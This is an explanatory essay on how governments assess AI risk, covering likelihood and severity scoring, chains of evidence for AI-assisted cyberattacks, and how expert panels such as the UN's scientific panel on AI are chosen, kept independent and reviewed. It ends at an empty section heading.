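# Experts and technical evidence in government AI risk assessments

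## What a government AI risk assessment is and what it must establish

A government AI risk assessment is a report, written by or for a government, that sets out what harm artificial intelligence could do, how likely and severe that harm is, and how much confidence each judgement deserves. Ministers and officials use these reports to decide what to prepare for and where to spend money. The harms include fraud, cyberattacks, biological weapons, lost jobs and AI systems that people can no longer control.

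An AI risk assessment is harder to write than a report on floods because AI systems change quickly and evidence about their effects comes in slowly. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on weak evidence, may lock in measures that do not work, but one that waits for strong evidence may act too late. Specialists also continue to disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British members of parliament. An assessor cannot resolve the dilemma, but can show readers which judgements rest on a test or a record and which rest on opinion.

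A government AI risk assessment differs from an AI strategy, a company safety report and a compliance check. An AI strategy sets out what a government wants from the technology, which doesn't require estimating probabilities. One example is the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues, 2025) describes as largely hands-off, with a call for the United States to win the race. A safety report covers a company's own models. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Governments can use these documents as evidence, but a company has a stake in the conclusions and no particular reason to find out, for example, how well British water companies maintain their servers. A compliance check is narrower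 still, because it covers only whether a company has done what a law such as the European Union's AI Act requires, and a company can meet every requirement and still add to a country's risk.

In practice, risk assessment and strategy overlap. In their report for the Dutch intelligence service AIVD and the regulator RDI, Gomes and colleagues both analyze threats to national security and argue for funding European computing power. A reader can accept the threat analysis and reject the spending, so it helps to consider the two separately.

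### The forms it takes

A national risk register is a list of emergencies for which a country should prepare, with a score for each. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July 2026, is the public version of the internal National Security Risk Assessment. It has 95 entries, but AI itself is not among the scored emergencies. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) distinguishes acute risks, which are sudden events such as a flood or a terrorist attack, from chronic ones, which weaken a country over years. Officials class AI as chronic, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assess it by a different method. AI enters the scored entries indirectly, because the officials responsible for an acute risk must show how chronic risks could make it worse. For instance, AI can automate parts of a cyberattack. The British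 science and technology department also keeps a separate AI risk register. It includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI, as the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in February 2026 in an answer available through Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Governments also buy assessments from consultants. In late 2022 the US State Department commissioned one from Gladstone AI, then a four-person company, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. VentureBeat reported that the firm spoke to more than 200 people, including cybersecurity experts, national security officials, and researchers and executives at the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). The resulting report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), opens with a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and do not reflect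 those of the State Department or the US government, so it is inaccurate to cite it as the State Department's warning.

An advisory council is a panel of outside experts whom a government consults. The White House's AI task force commissioned a report on AI risk from one such council, the President's council of science advisers (PCAST). The task force adopted its charter in October 2026, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

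In an intelligence assessment, analysts combine secret and public material to judge what adversaries can do and will probably do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the spy agency GCHQ, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025 and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028, in November 2026. The analysts draw on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources, but outsiders see their judgements without most of the evidence. The analysts also use a fixed vocabulary in which a phrase such as "highly likely" stands for a set range of probabilities.

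The last form is the international scientific synthesis, in which researchers from many countries review the existing studies. The International AI Safety Report is the main example, and it makes no policy recommendations.

### Hazard, exposure, likelihood, severity and uncertainty

One entry in the British register shows what its ratings mean. An attacker breaks into the systems that run a water company's equipment and installs destructive software, leaving staff unable to monitor or control the plant. Recovery could take several months. The government puts the likelihood at 5–25% and the impact at "moderate", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. A "moderate" impact covers up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

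The hazard is the thing that can do damage, here an attacker with destructive software. Exposure is who and what it could harm, here the water companies whose control systems an outsider can reach and the households that depend on them. A hazard does no harm if nothing is exposed to it, and exposure can grow while the hazard stays the same. For example, the NCSC judged in 2025 that British organisations were giving attackers more to attack by building AI into their own systems.

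Likelihood is the chance that the event happens within a stated period. British officials assess malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, because malicious threats change faster. The cyberattack on the water company and a future pandemic both sit in the 5–25% band, but the periods differ, so the shared band does not mean they are equally likely. If the yearly chance of the cyberattack stays constant, a two-year probability *p* becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^2.5 over five years, which turns 5–25% into roughly 12–51%. Verbal labels are less reliable than numbers. The officials' guide labels the 5–25% band "High" for the pandemic, while Infosecurity Magazine calls it "highly unlikely" for cyberattacks.

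Severity is the amount of harm an event would cause. British officials call it impact and score it from 1 to 5, according to the worst consequences across seven areas that include human welfare, essential services and the economy. They score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. This method is sensible for deciding how many backup generators to buy, but it suits AI less well because some AI scientists worry most about outcomes that an official could easily classify as highly unlikely extremes.

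Uncertainty is how far the assessor's knowledge falls short of what the judgement needs, and it is separate from likelihood. One assessor may estimate a likelihood of 10% from decades of flood records, while another may give the same figure as a guess. A confidence level, which is a stated rating of how well the evidence supports a finding, lets the reader tell the two estimates apart.

### A risk as a chain of claims

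A single likelihood figure for an AI risk usually covers several claims, and different people know about each of them. For an AI-assisted cyberattack the claims are roughly these:

1. An AI model has the capability to carry out some part of an attack.
2. An attacker can get the model.
3. The model lets the attacker do more than existing tools would.
4. The target's defences fail.
5. Harm follows.

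The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* contains a coarser version, common in national security work, in which risk is a function of threat (who acts, and with what abilities), vulnerability and consequence. This version groups capability, access and improvement over existing tools under threat. Assessing them separately is useful because there can be excellent evidence for one and almost none for another.

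The probability of the whole chain is the product of its links, where each link's probability assumes that the earlier links have held:

P(harm through AI) = P(capability) × P(access | capability) × P(improvement | capability and access) × P(defences fail | all of these) × P(harm | all of these)

Suppose an assessor puts every link at 80%. Each claim is likely on its own, but the product is only about 33%. If the assessor then learns that defences would fail only 10% of the time, the product drops to about 4%, however strong the evidence on capability. The assessor also has to estimate each link given the others. A very capable model makes defences more likely to fail, so treating the links as unrelated can produce a figure that is much too low. The improvement link differs from the rest because it concerns what AI adds to the harm. If a water company suffers a disastrous attack in which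 AI made no difference, the harm counts as cyber risk but not as risk added by AI.

British evidence from late 2026 bears on every link, and it is uneven.

**Capability.** The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Two AI models solved its hardest range, in which the testers had planted no flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in response on 1 December, described the result as "a significant step up in cyber capability". The result is strong evidence that the models can do the task on a range. It is weaker evidence about live targets, because there is often a gap between what a system does in a test and how reliably it works in the world, as the Federation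 of American Scientists warns. In May 2025 the NCSC had judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely in the period to 2027. The range result does not by itself overturn that judgement, but the judgement now needs to be reviewed before anyone relies on it.

Criminals can use a model only if they can get access to it. In 2025 the NCSC expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, and expected most other groups to adapt commercial and open-source models. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by 24 November 2026 NCSC staff were describing attackers who combined ready-made hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to companies' models. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were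 using one of these hacking frameworks, Artex.

**Improvement over existing tools.** The same NCSC staff wrote that the tools the AI agents use "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", and also that the frameworks give attackers an uplift. These claims are probably consistent. The weaknesses and the tools are old, but the frameworks work faster, search exhaustively, learn at once from failure and cost little to run. Assessors should state whether they asked if AI enables new kinds of attack or if it enables more attacks, because the answers will differ.

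**Defences.** The evidence on defences is more mixed than the capability result suggests. The NCSC staff thought that good standard practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen, and the frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now. But many organisations do not follow good practice. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the government found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical, when it tried frontier AI on its own live networks. In its annual review, the NCSC expects the structural advantage to stay with defenders, who own their systems and can change them. But David Chismon, one of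 its chief technology officers, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defences are immature. The two forecasts are compatible if they refer to different periods.

**Harm.** In the year to 31 August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks. It gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. Government research puts the cost of malicious cyber activity to British organisations at £14.7 billion a year, and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover alone reported direct costs of about £196 million from an attack in 2025. These are good measures of the harm cyberattacks do, but they can't be used to work out how much of it comes from AI, because nobody has separated the attacks in which AI made a difference from the rest. The NCSC's annual figures also exclude the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that the agency announced in late November,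 because that rise began in September.

The NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. This forecast covers capability, access and use, so it would come true even if the malware worked no better than ordinary malware and the target's defences stopped it.

### Who can test each claim

Here, an AI scientist is a researcher who builds, trains, tests or studies AI systems, whether in a university, company, institute or government body. A domain expert is a specialist in the field where the harm would occur, such as cybersecurity, biology or labour economics. A primary source is first-hand evidence: a test result, a dataset, an incident record, or testimony from someone who did or saw the work. AI scientists can provide this evidence for only part of the chain.

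| Claim | Sources that can test it | Are AI scientists first-hand sources? |
|---|---|---|
| A model has the capability | Evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves | Yes, if they built or tested the model |
| An attacker can get it | Companies' account records, tools recovered from attacks, criminal markets, intelligence | In part: they know how well safeguards hold and what it takes to run an open model |
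| It improves on existing tools | Uplift studies, which compare people doing a task with and without AI; accounts from incident responders | Yes, if they ran the study, usually together with security specialists |
| Defences fail | Network operators, authorised test attacks, records of which systems have security fixes | Rarely |
| Harm follows | Incident records, engineers, doctors, economists, official statistics | No |

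The "if" clauses in the table are important because a junior engineer who ran a test has a better claim to be a primary source on it than an eminent AI scientist who comments on it, even though the scientist's opinion is informed. An assessment that relies only on AI scientists will tend to be strong on capability and weak on defences and harm. A panel of security officials and economists has the opposite problem. It may describe in detail the harm a failed water supply would do, but have only press coverage to go on when judging whether an AI model could cause the failure.

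### Four roles for an expert

An expert can contribute to a report by writing it, reviewing it, giving an interview or producing research that it cites, so the complaint that a report had no AI scientists behind it can mean different things.

Gomes and colleagues' report for the Dutch government shows why it helps to be specific. Its four authors work at Clingendael, an institute of international relations, on subjects such as the geopolitics of technology and strategic foresight. On a strict reading, then, the report has no AI scientists among its authors. But they interviewed experts, ran a scenario workshop to get AI specialists' views, and sent a draft for comment to two outside groups, AI36 and Clingendael's council on general-purpose AI. They write that they alone are responsible for the content.

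That last sentence matters because authors decide what a report covers. The Clingendael report leaves out artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI at least as capable and adaptable as humans across most tasks, and extrapolates from what it calls narrow AI. Its interviewees may have agreed with this choice or objected strongly. Interviewees answer the questions they are asked and have no control over how a report uses their answers. Similarly, Gladstone AI's 200 conversations show that the firm consulted widely, but not that anyone it spoke to endorsed its conclusions.

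Reviewers see the text and can catch errors, but generally cannot insist on a change. British practice gives them a formal role. In a method paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), government departments fill in a spreadsheet with the likelihood and impact of each scenario, and expert groups challenge the work. The paper lists ten such groups, on subjects including cybersecurity, economics and behavioural science, but none on AI. It predates the current register, for which officials describe panels from industry, academia, charities and local bodies, so the gap may no longer exist.

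Researchers whose work is cited have the least control over how the report uses their contribution. They may not know that the report exists, and the report's author can misread their study or cite it after newer models have made it obsolete. But theirs is the only one of the four contributions that readers can check without asking anyone, because they can look up the study.

Each gap causes a different problem. Without AI scientists among the authors, a report may define its subject badly or omit a whole class of risk. If no AI scientists review the draft, technical mistakes are likely to remain in the published report. If the authors interview none, they will miss what researchers have learned but not yet published, which is a serious loss in a field that changes month by month. If they cite no research by AI scientists, there may be no tests to support the report's claims about capability.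 Critics who say a report lacks AI scientists should therefore specify which of these roles they mean, and a government that commissions a report can avoid much of the argument by publishing the names of the people in each role.

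## Choosing the experts and protecting their independence

Publishing the names of a report's writers, reviewers, interviewees and cited researchers is useful only if the government chose suitable people. The government should first list the expertise that each claim needs, then invite nominations and select people for competence and range of views. It should then collect disclosures of their interests, assign roles, arrange outside review, and publish the comments and dissents. Officials who start with names tend to pick experts they already know, and they find out what those experts can't answer only after drafting has begun.

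Two international efforts have had to choose experts and protect their independence mostly in public: the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Neither produces a national assessment, but a government can learn from which of their arrangements work and which don't.

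### What each kind of expert can attest

The experts should cover each claim in the chain that the risk assessment relies on. For an AI-assisted attack on a water company, they would include someone who has tested AI models on hacking tasks, an investigator who has handled real break-ins, an engineer who runs water control systems, and an official who knows which households and hospitals would go without water. Before anyone suggests names, it helps to write down the question each expert must answer, because officials readily ask eminent experts about things outside their field.

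| Group | Can attest | Cannot attest |
|---|---|---|
| AI scientists | How models work and fail, what a test result means, what may soon be technically possible | Whether criminals would bother, how a hospital would cope, how much harm would follow |
| Independent evaluators | What a particular model did under stated conditions, when the developer did not control the test | What models they have had no access to can do, or how a model behaves among millions of users |
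| Security specialists | How attackers work, which tools they use, which defences hold | Why a model behaves as it does, or how fast models will improve |
| Domain experts | Which steps towards harm are hard, and what an accident or attack would do | Whether a model can do the hard steps, unless they have tested it |
| Social scientists | How people and organisations use AI, who gains and loses, whether AI caused an apparent effect | Technical capability, or the observed effects of systems that nobody has deployed |
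| Affected groups | What happened to them, including harms that official statistics miss | How common their experience is, or whether AI caused it |

AI scientists differ widely in their expertise. The UN panel includes specialists in optimisation algorithms, data visualisation and natural language processing, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. None of the biographies mentions testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but they are only a few sentences long, so this is weak evidence of a gap. A panel that reviews existing research needs members who can judge the quality of such tests, though it doesn't have to run them itself.

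Officials often consult affected groups last, when they can only comment on a finished draft. These groups are more useful at the start, because someone who lost a benefit payment to a faulty algorithm may know of a harm that nobody has listed.

### Nominations and selection

The UN held an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to its *FAQ*. According to António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres recommended 40 people, about one applicant in 65, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years.

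The UN General Assembly resolution that founded the panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the selection criteria: outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and regional and gender balance. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. The resulting panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries.

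These criteria do not include range of opinion on disputed questions, such as whether people could lose control of advanced AI. Geographic balance probably helps a little, but 40 people from 37 countries could still hold much the same view. One easy way for a national government to check for range of opinion more directly is to ask each nominee to name a competent colleague who disagrees with them, and then invite some of those colleagues.

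The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Ukraine supported the initiative but was concerned about a conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, and its delegate objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the members, according to the Inquirer. The objection about transparency has some force, because the UN's public answers give the criteria and the number of applicants but do not explain how the reviewers scored candidates or narrowed 2,600 names to 40. A government can avoid this complaint with little effort by publishing the scoring method before it opens the call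 for applications and a short reason for each appointment afterwards.

An open call brings in people whom officials would not have thought of, but reviewing the applications takes time. A ministry with six months to produce a report could run a short call, then directly invite experts in any area on its list that the call did not cover.

### When the best-informed scientists work for developers

The hardest problem in choosing experts for an AI risk assessment is that many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. Those companies also own much of the newest data on what the models can do. Industry funds a large share of academic AI research too, so excluding company employees would still leave some experts with a stake in the outcome.

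The UN panel has members who work at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Another works at the Russian bank Sberbank and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Oweke pointed out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. Yet when the United Nations announced the panel's first report, it described the members as "independent of any government, company or institution". That is true of their role on the panel but not of their employment. Each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. This should stop an employer from dictating text, but members may still know which findings their employers would not welcome.

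Experts can have stakes in a risk assessment beyond money from developers. Evaluation organisations may get more funding if governments take AI risks seriously. Scientists who have spent years warning of catastrophe, or mocking such warnings, have reputations to protect. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, is also co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. These interests don't imply bad faith, but a disclosure form that covers only salaries and shares will miss many of them.

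There are four common remedies, and each works for a different kind of conflict.

A government can exclude anyone with a tie to a developer. Article 68 of the EU's AI Act does this for the scientific panel that advises on general-purpose models, requiring its members to be independent of any provider of AI systems. Exclusion makes sense there because the panel's tasks include advising on which models pose systemic risk (European Commission, 2025), a classification that brings legal duties for particular companies. The drawback is losing people who have trained the largest models. Officials also have to decide what counts as a tie. A former employee who still holds shares clearly has one, but a professor whose students use a company's free computing credits is a harder case.

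**Disclosure.** The UN resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and requires members to keep doing so. Governments strengthened this rule during negotiations; an earlier draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose. But readers of the first report could not see the declarations, and Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticized this in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The first report names four donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions.

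Tucker and colleagues compared the practice of three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of each expert's declaration, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. They preferred the European Medicines Agency's model for AI. It seems the right choice for a national assessment too, with an exception for home addresses and similar details. Disclosure still has a serious limit, because readers learn that someone had an interest but not which sentences it affected.

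**Recusal** lets an expert stay on the panel but take no part in decisions that affect their employer. Tucker and colleagues recommend a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules for recusal. Recusal works well for narrow conflicts, such as when a Google DeepMind employee leaves the room while the rest of the panel discusses a Google model's test results. It works badly for questions that concern every frontier developer, such as whether current models help novices make biological weapons. Employees of all the developers would have to leave, and the panel would lose their knowledge when it needs it most.

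**Balance.** A panel can include people with opposing interests, who may catch each other's errors. This lets the panel keep their expertise, and it is often the only practical remedy for intellectual commitments, since experts cannot recuse themselves from their own opinions. But opposing biases do not reliably cancel out, especially if most of the qualified people lean the same way. Crude balancing can also give weak arguments as much space as strong ones.

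It is probably best to combine these remedies by giving people different roles. Developers' employees can give evidence and review drafts, while people without such ties write the text and settle disputes. The International AI Safety Report comes close to this. None of its writers lists a frontier developer as an affiliation, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 18 companies that reviewed it. The UN panel, by contrast, includes company employees among its authors, which gives it more direct knowledge of how developers work but makes any favourable statement about industry easier to attack.

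### Balance and openness in American law

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act addresses these questions. Congress passed it in 1972 out of concern that private interests were shaping policy through committees the public could not see. It covers groups that the president or a federal agency sets up or uses for advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. This includes the president's council of science advisers, which is preparing the White House task force's report on AI risk.

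The balance duty has two parts. Membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and in terms of the committee's functions. The agency must also make sure that neither the official who appoints the members nor any special interest improperly influences the advice. The openness duties are more specific:

- The committee needs a charter that states its purpose, and it generally expires after two years unless the government renews it.
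- The agency announces each meeting in advance in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.
- Members of the public may attend meetings and submit written statements.
- The committee keeps detailed minutes and makes its working papers available.
- A federal official approves the agenda and attends every meeting.

An agency can close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, among other listed reasons. Both come up often in work on AI risk, so a committee on frontier models could lawfully do much of its work in private.

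American practice also distinguishes two kinds of outside member. Some give independent judgement as temporary government employees. Criminal law bars them from matters in which they have a financial interest, unless an official grants a waiver because the government's need for their services outweighs the conflict. Others represent an interest, such as an industry or a trade union, and the financial conflict rules do not apply to them because everyone knows whom they speak for. An AI company's chief scientist could reasonably serve as a representative, but presenting the same person as a neutral expert would be misleading.

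The Act has large gaps. Subcommittees that report to the main committee rather than directly to the agency can generally meet in private, so the public session may do little more than approve a finished draft. In *Byrd v. EPA* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover a panel that a contractor had chosen and run for the Environmental Protection Agency. The State Department bought its 2024 assessment from Gladstone AI, so the Act probably did not cover that work either. The balance duty is also hard to enforce, because the law contains no measure of fairness and courts have disagreed about whether they can judge it. Because the Act governs only points of view and procedure, a committee can satisfy every rule without a member who has tested an AI model, and the government has to check competence separately.

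### Who writes, and who has the last word

The International AI Safety Report has over 30 writers working under Bengio. Two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and three chapter leads direct the work. The writers hold a fairly wide range of views. They include Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who has argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually, and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who has studied how AI could rapidly speed up its own development.

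Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues list China among these countries, but not the United States. The panel gives only technical feedback. The writers jointly had full discretion over the content, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report. Governments can therefore object to a passage but cannot block it.

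This arrangement is quick, and it gives critics a named person to hold responsible, but anyone who distrusts the chair can discount the whole report. The report's independence also depends more on a written undertaking than on separation of staff. The secretariat comes from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, and the British Crown owns the copyright. There is no sign that either institution changed a finding. But a government that copies the model for a report on its own country would be in a more delicate position, because its ministers would have more at stake in the conclusions. Its contract with the writers should guarantee their discretion and set a deadline for publishing whatever they deliver.

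The UN panel's mandate is broader. It must produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and it can add shorter thematic briefs. The reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. They cover only non-military AI, so a defence ministry can't rely on the panel for an account of autonomous weapons. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. By late November they had issued a second thematic brief, on how countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models (Xinhua, *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*, 2026). The next annual report is due to inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent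 International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

Less is public about the panel's internal organisation. The resolution allows working groups "as needed", and Guterres told the members at the first meeting to "form focused working groups", according to the United Nations. The preliminary report covers seven domains, including economic implications, security and human rights. However, the panel's account of the process (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) does not mention working groups or match members to domains, so a reader can't tell whether anyone with a background in cybersecurity drafted the findings on cyberattacks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) describes a more open design, in which each working group would publish a report as a preliminary draft, then an update six months later.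 Specialists could correct mistakes in the drafts before the annual report repeated them.

The panel also began without rules of procedure. Oweke wrote that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any government influence. The IPCC's member states set its rules in a plenary, but the UN panel's leaders have to write the rules themselves.

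The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings need no UN approval. Drafting staff from the United Nations University report to the panel on substance and to the university on administration. This split is sensible and easy to copy. But the secretariat is part of the UN's digital office, which has its own policy aims, and Tucker and colleagues want a firmer separation.

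The two bodies also share people. Besides Bengio, the computer scientists Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. This overlap is unsurprising in a field with few senior scientists, but a government that finds the same conclusion in both reports should not treat the two as independent confirmation.

### Outside review and published disagreement

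Specialists outside the writing team review early drafts of the International AI Safety Report. A combined draft then goes to the government nominees, the senior advisers, the 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations. The writers incorporate feedback "where appropriate". Five of these civil society organisations, including the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also had staff among the writers, so their reviews were not entirely external. The published description of the process has no step for releasing the comments, so if OpenAI and a human rights group had asked for opposite changes to the same paragraph, readers would not know which had succeeded.

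The 2024 interim report, an earlier edition, offers a small example of better practice. The Irish representative on its advisory panel published a short dissent calling the report's general tone "excessively negative", so readers know that one government's nominee objected and why.

The UN panel's report carries a disclaimer that it represents a "broad consensus" and that its members do not each endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues criticised this as smoothing over disagreement, since the panel's stated task includes documenting where scientists differ. The criticism seems fair, because 40 members from so many disciplines almost certainly had some real disputes, and readers cannot tell what they were. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that the IPCC seeks agreement through repeated discussion rather than voting. When its authors cannot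 agree, they can describe the competing interpretations and attach dissenting comments.

A national assessment can publish review comments and dissents in two annexes. The first would list each substantive review comment, the reviewer's name and employer, and the writers' response. It would leave out classified details and trade secrets and note where it had done so. The second would hold signed dissents of a page or two, which any writer or panel member could file. Disagreement over probabilities needs a more structured method. Some reviewers will be less blunt if they know their comments will be published, but publication also makes heavy lobbying by a company or campaign group visible.

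### A dispute over the definition of AI

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the UN report's definition of AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", wording the panel may have regarded as neutral. Salvaggio compared it with earlier official definitions. The 2019 definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that people design to operate with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both references in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design, but the UN panel dropped it again, along with any mention of objectives. Salvaggio argued that policies built on such a definition will overlook the people who make and deploy AI.

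The criticism is correct about the definition itself, which includes no developer, owner or user. Humans appear in the explanation that follows, but only as the source of the texts, images and code that models learn from.

It is much less convincing as a description of the whole report. The panel writes that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, and warns about the concentration of power in a few firms. The report also covers developers' decisions to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds. Salvaggio himself quotes its statement that the "primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions". He considers this an exception, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the report erases human responsibility.

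Many of the sentences about harm still have a problem, because AI is the grammatical subject and nobody makes a decision. For example, the panel writes that without certain investments "AI risks widening inequality". The sentence doesn't mention an employer who replaces staff or a government that fails to fund retraining, which makes both harder to identify. Salvaggio also links the definition to Bengio's concern with existential risk, but the evidence for that is thin, because 40 people put their names to the report and the OECD had removed "human-defined" three years earlier.

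A law can hold people responsible for AI without mentioning them in its definition of AI. The EU's AI Act does this by defining "provider" and "deployer" separately and assigning duties to each. A government assessment could similarly state, for every risk, who builds the system, who decides to use it and who could prevent the harm. A lawyer or social scientist on the writing team would probably notice if those names were missing.

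### One assessment or two

All these arrangements involve trade-offs between speed, technical depth and political support. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single body could achieve all three. They wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, after a workshop with Oxford researchers. A narrow report on advanced AI would frustrate countries that care more about benefiting from the technology. A broad one would take longer and give governments more to disagree about. Involving officials in the drafting makes them more likely to accept the findings but also lets political interests influence the text, especially where the science is uncertain.

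Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports. The UN would produce one through a broad process modeled on the IPCC, with deep involvement from governments. The IPCC's summary for policymakers needs line-by-line approval from 195 governments, and a full IPCC cycle takes five to seven years. Independent scientists would separately publish a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, and governments would do little more than endorse its scope. The two bodies would share some staff and advisers, but neither would have to wait for the other. Pouget and colleagues considered three hosts for the scientists' report. The network of government AI safety institutes had technical knowledge but few member countries. The OECD had a strong record with annual reports but a reputation as a rich countries' club. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, had a wider reach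 but less secure funding.

Governments adopted only half of this plan. The scientists' report continues, with a narrower scope that Bengio and colleagues chose partly to complement the UN panel. But instead of an IPCC for AI, the UN created a scientist-led panel that reports every year without government approval of the text. This is close to the design that Pouget and colleagues advised against, because they feared it would dilute the treatment of AI risks and still fail to win political support. They may have been wrong about dilution, since Tucker and colleagues complain of too much attention to frontier AI and catastrophe and too little to the everyday harms of existing systems. It is too early to tell whether the panel will win political support, although the American vote against it is a bad sign.

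The proposal also works within one country. Independent scientists can write the technical assessment on a fixed timetable, while ministries, companies, unions and the public consider what matters most and what to do in a separate, slower process. Officials then have no reason to negotiate over the scientists' wording, because they can express their own views in the slower process.

Bommasani, who also helped write the International AI Safety Report, sees a different gap. Researchers produce evidence and review it in reports such as Bengio's, but he thinks no established process helps AI scientists reach agreement. He proposed that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, take on this job. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and the conference has more standing among AI scientists than a government summit. He suggested three trials: a year-round working group, a track for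 papers that try to settle policy-relevant disputes, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. The first topics could be which evaluations deserve trust and whether a law should apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Both are technical enough for AI scientists to have something particular to contribute.

Some object that policy is not the conference's business, but Bommasani points out that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy. Others object that the field is too divided. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed strongly before the IPCC, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure things. This second reply is persuasive for choosing evaluations but less so for extreme risks. As he acknowledges, critics of the IPCC have argued that seeking consensus leads authors to play down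 extreme possibilities, and AI experts also disagree most about these possibilities.

His answer on industry influence is weaker. NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for funding, and many of its attendees work for them. Bommasani believes the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in paper review, but those rules mainly keep reviewers away from the work of their colleagues and collaborators. A legal threshold for training computation would affect every large developer at once, so nearly everyone with industry funding would have a stake in it. If a government wants to use a NeurIPS survey in its assessment, it should ask the organisers to report the answers of company-funded and other researchers separately.

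## Testing AI systems and reading the results

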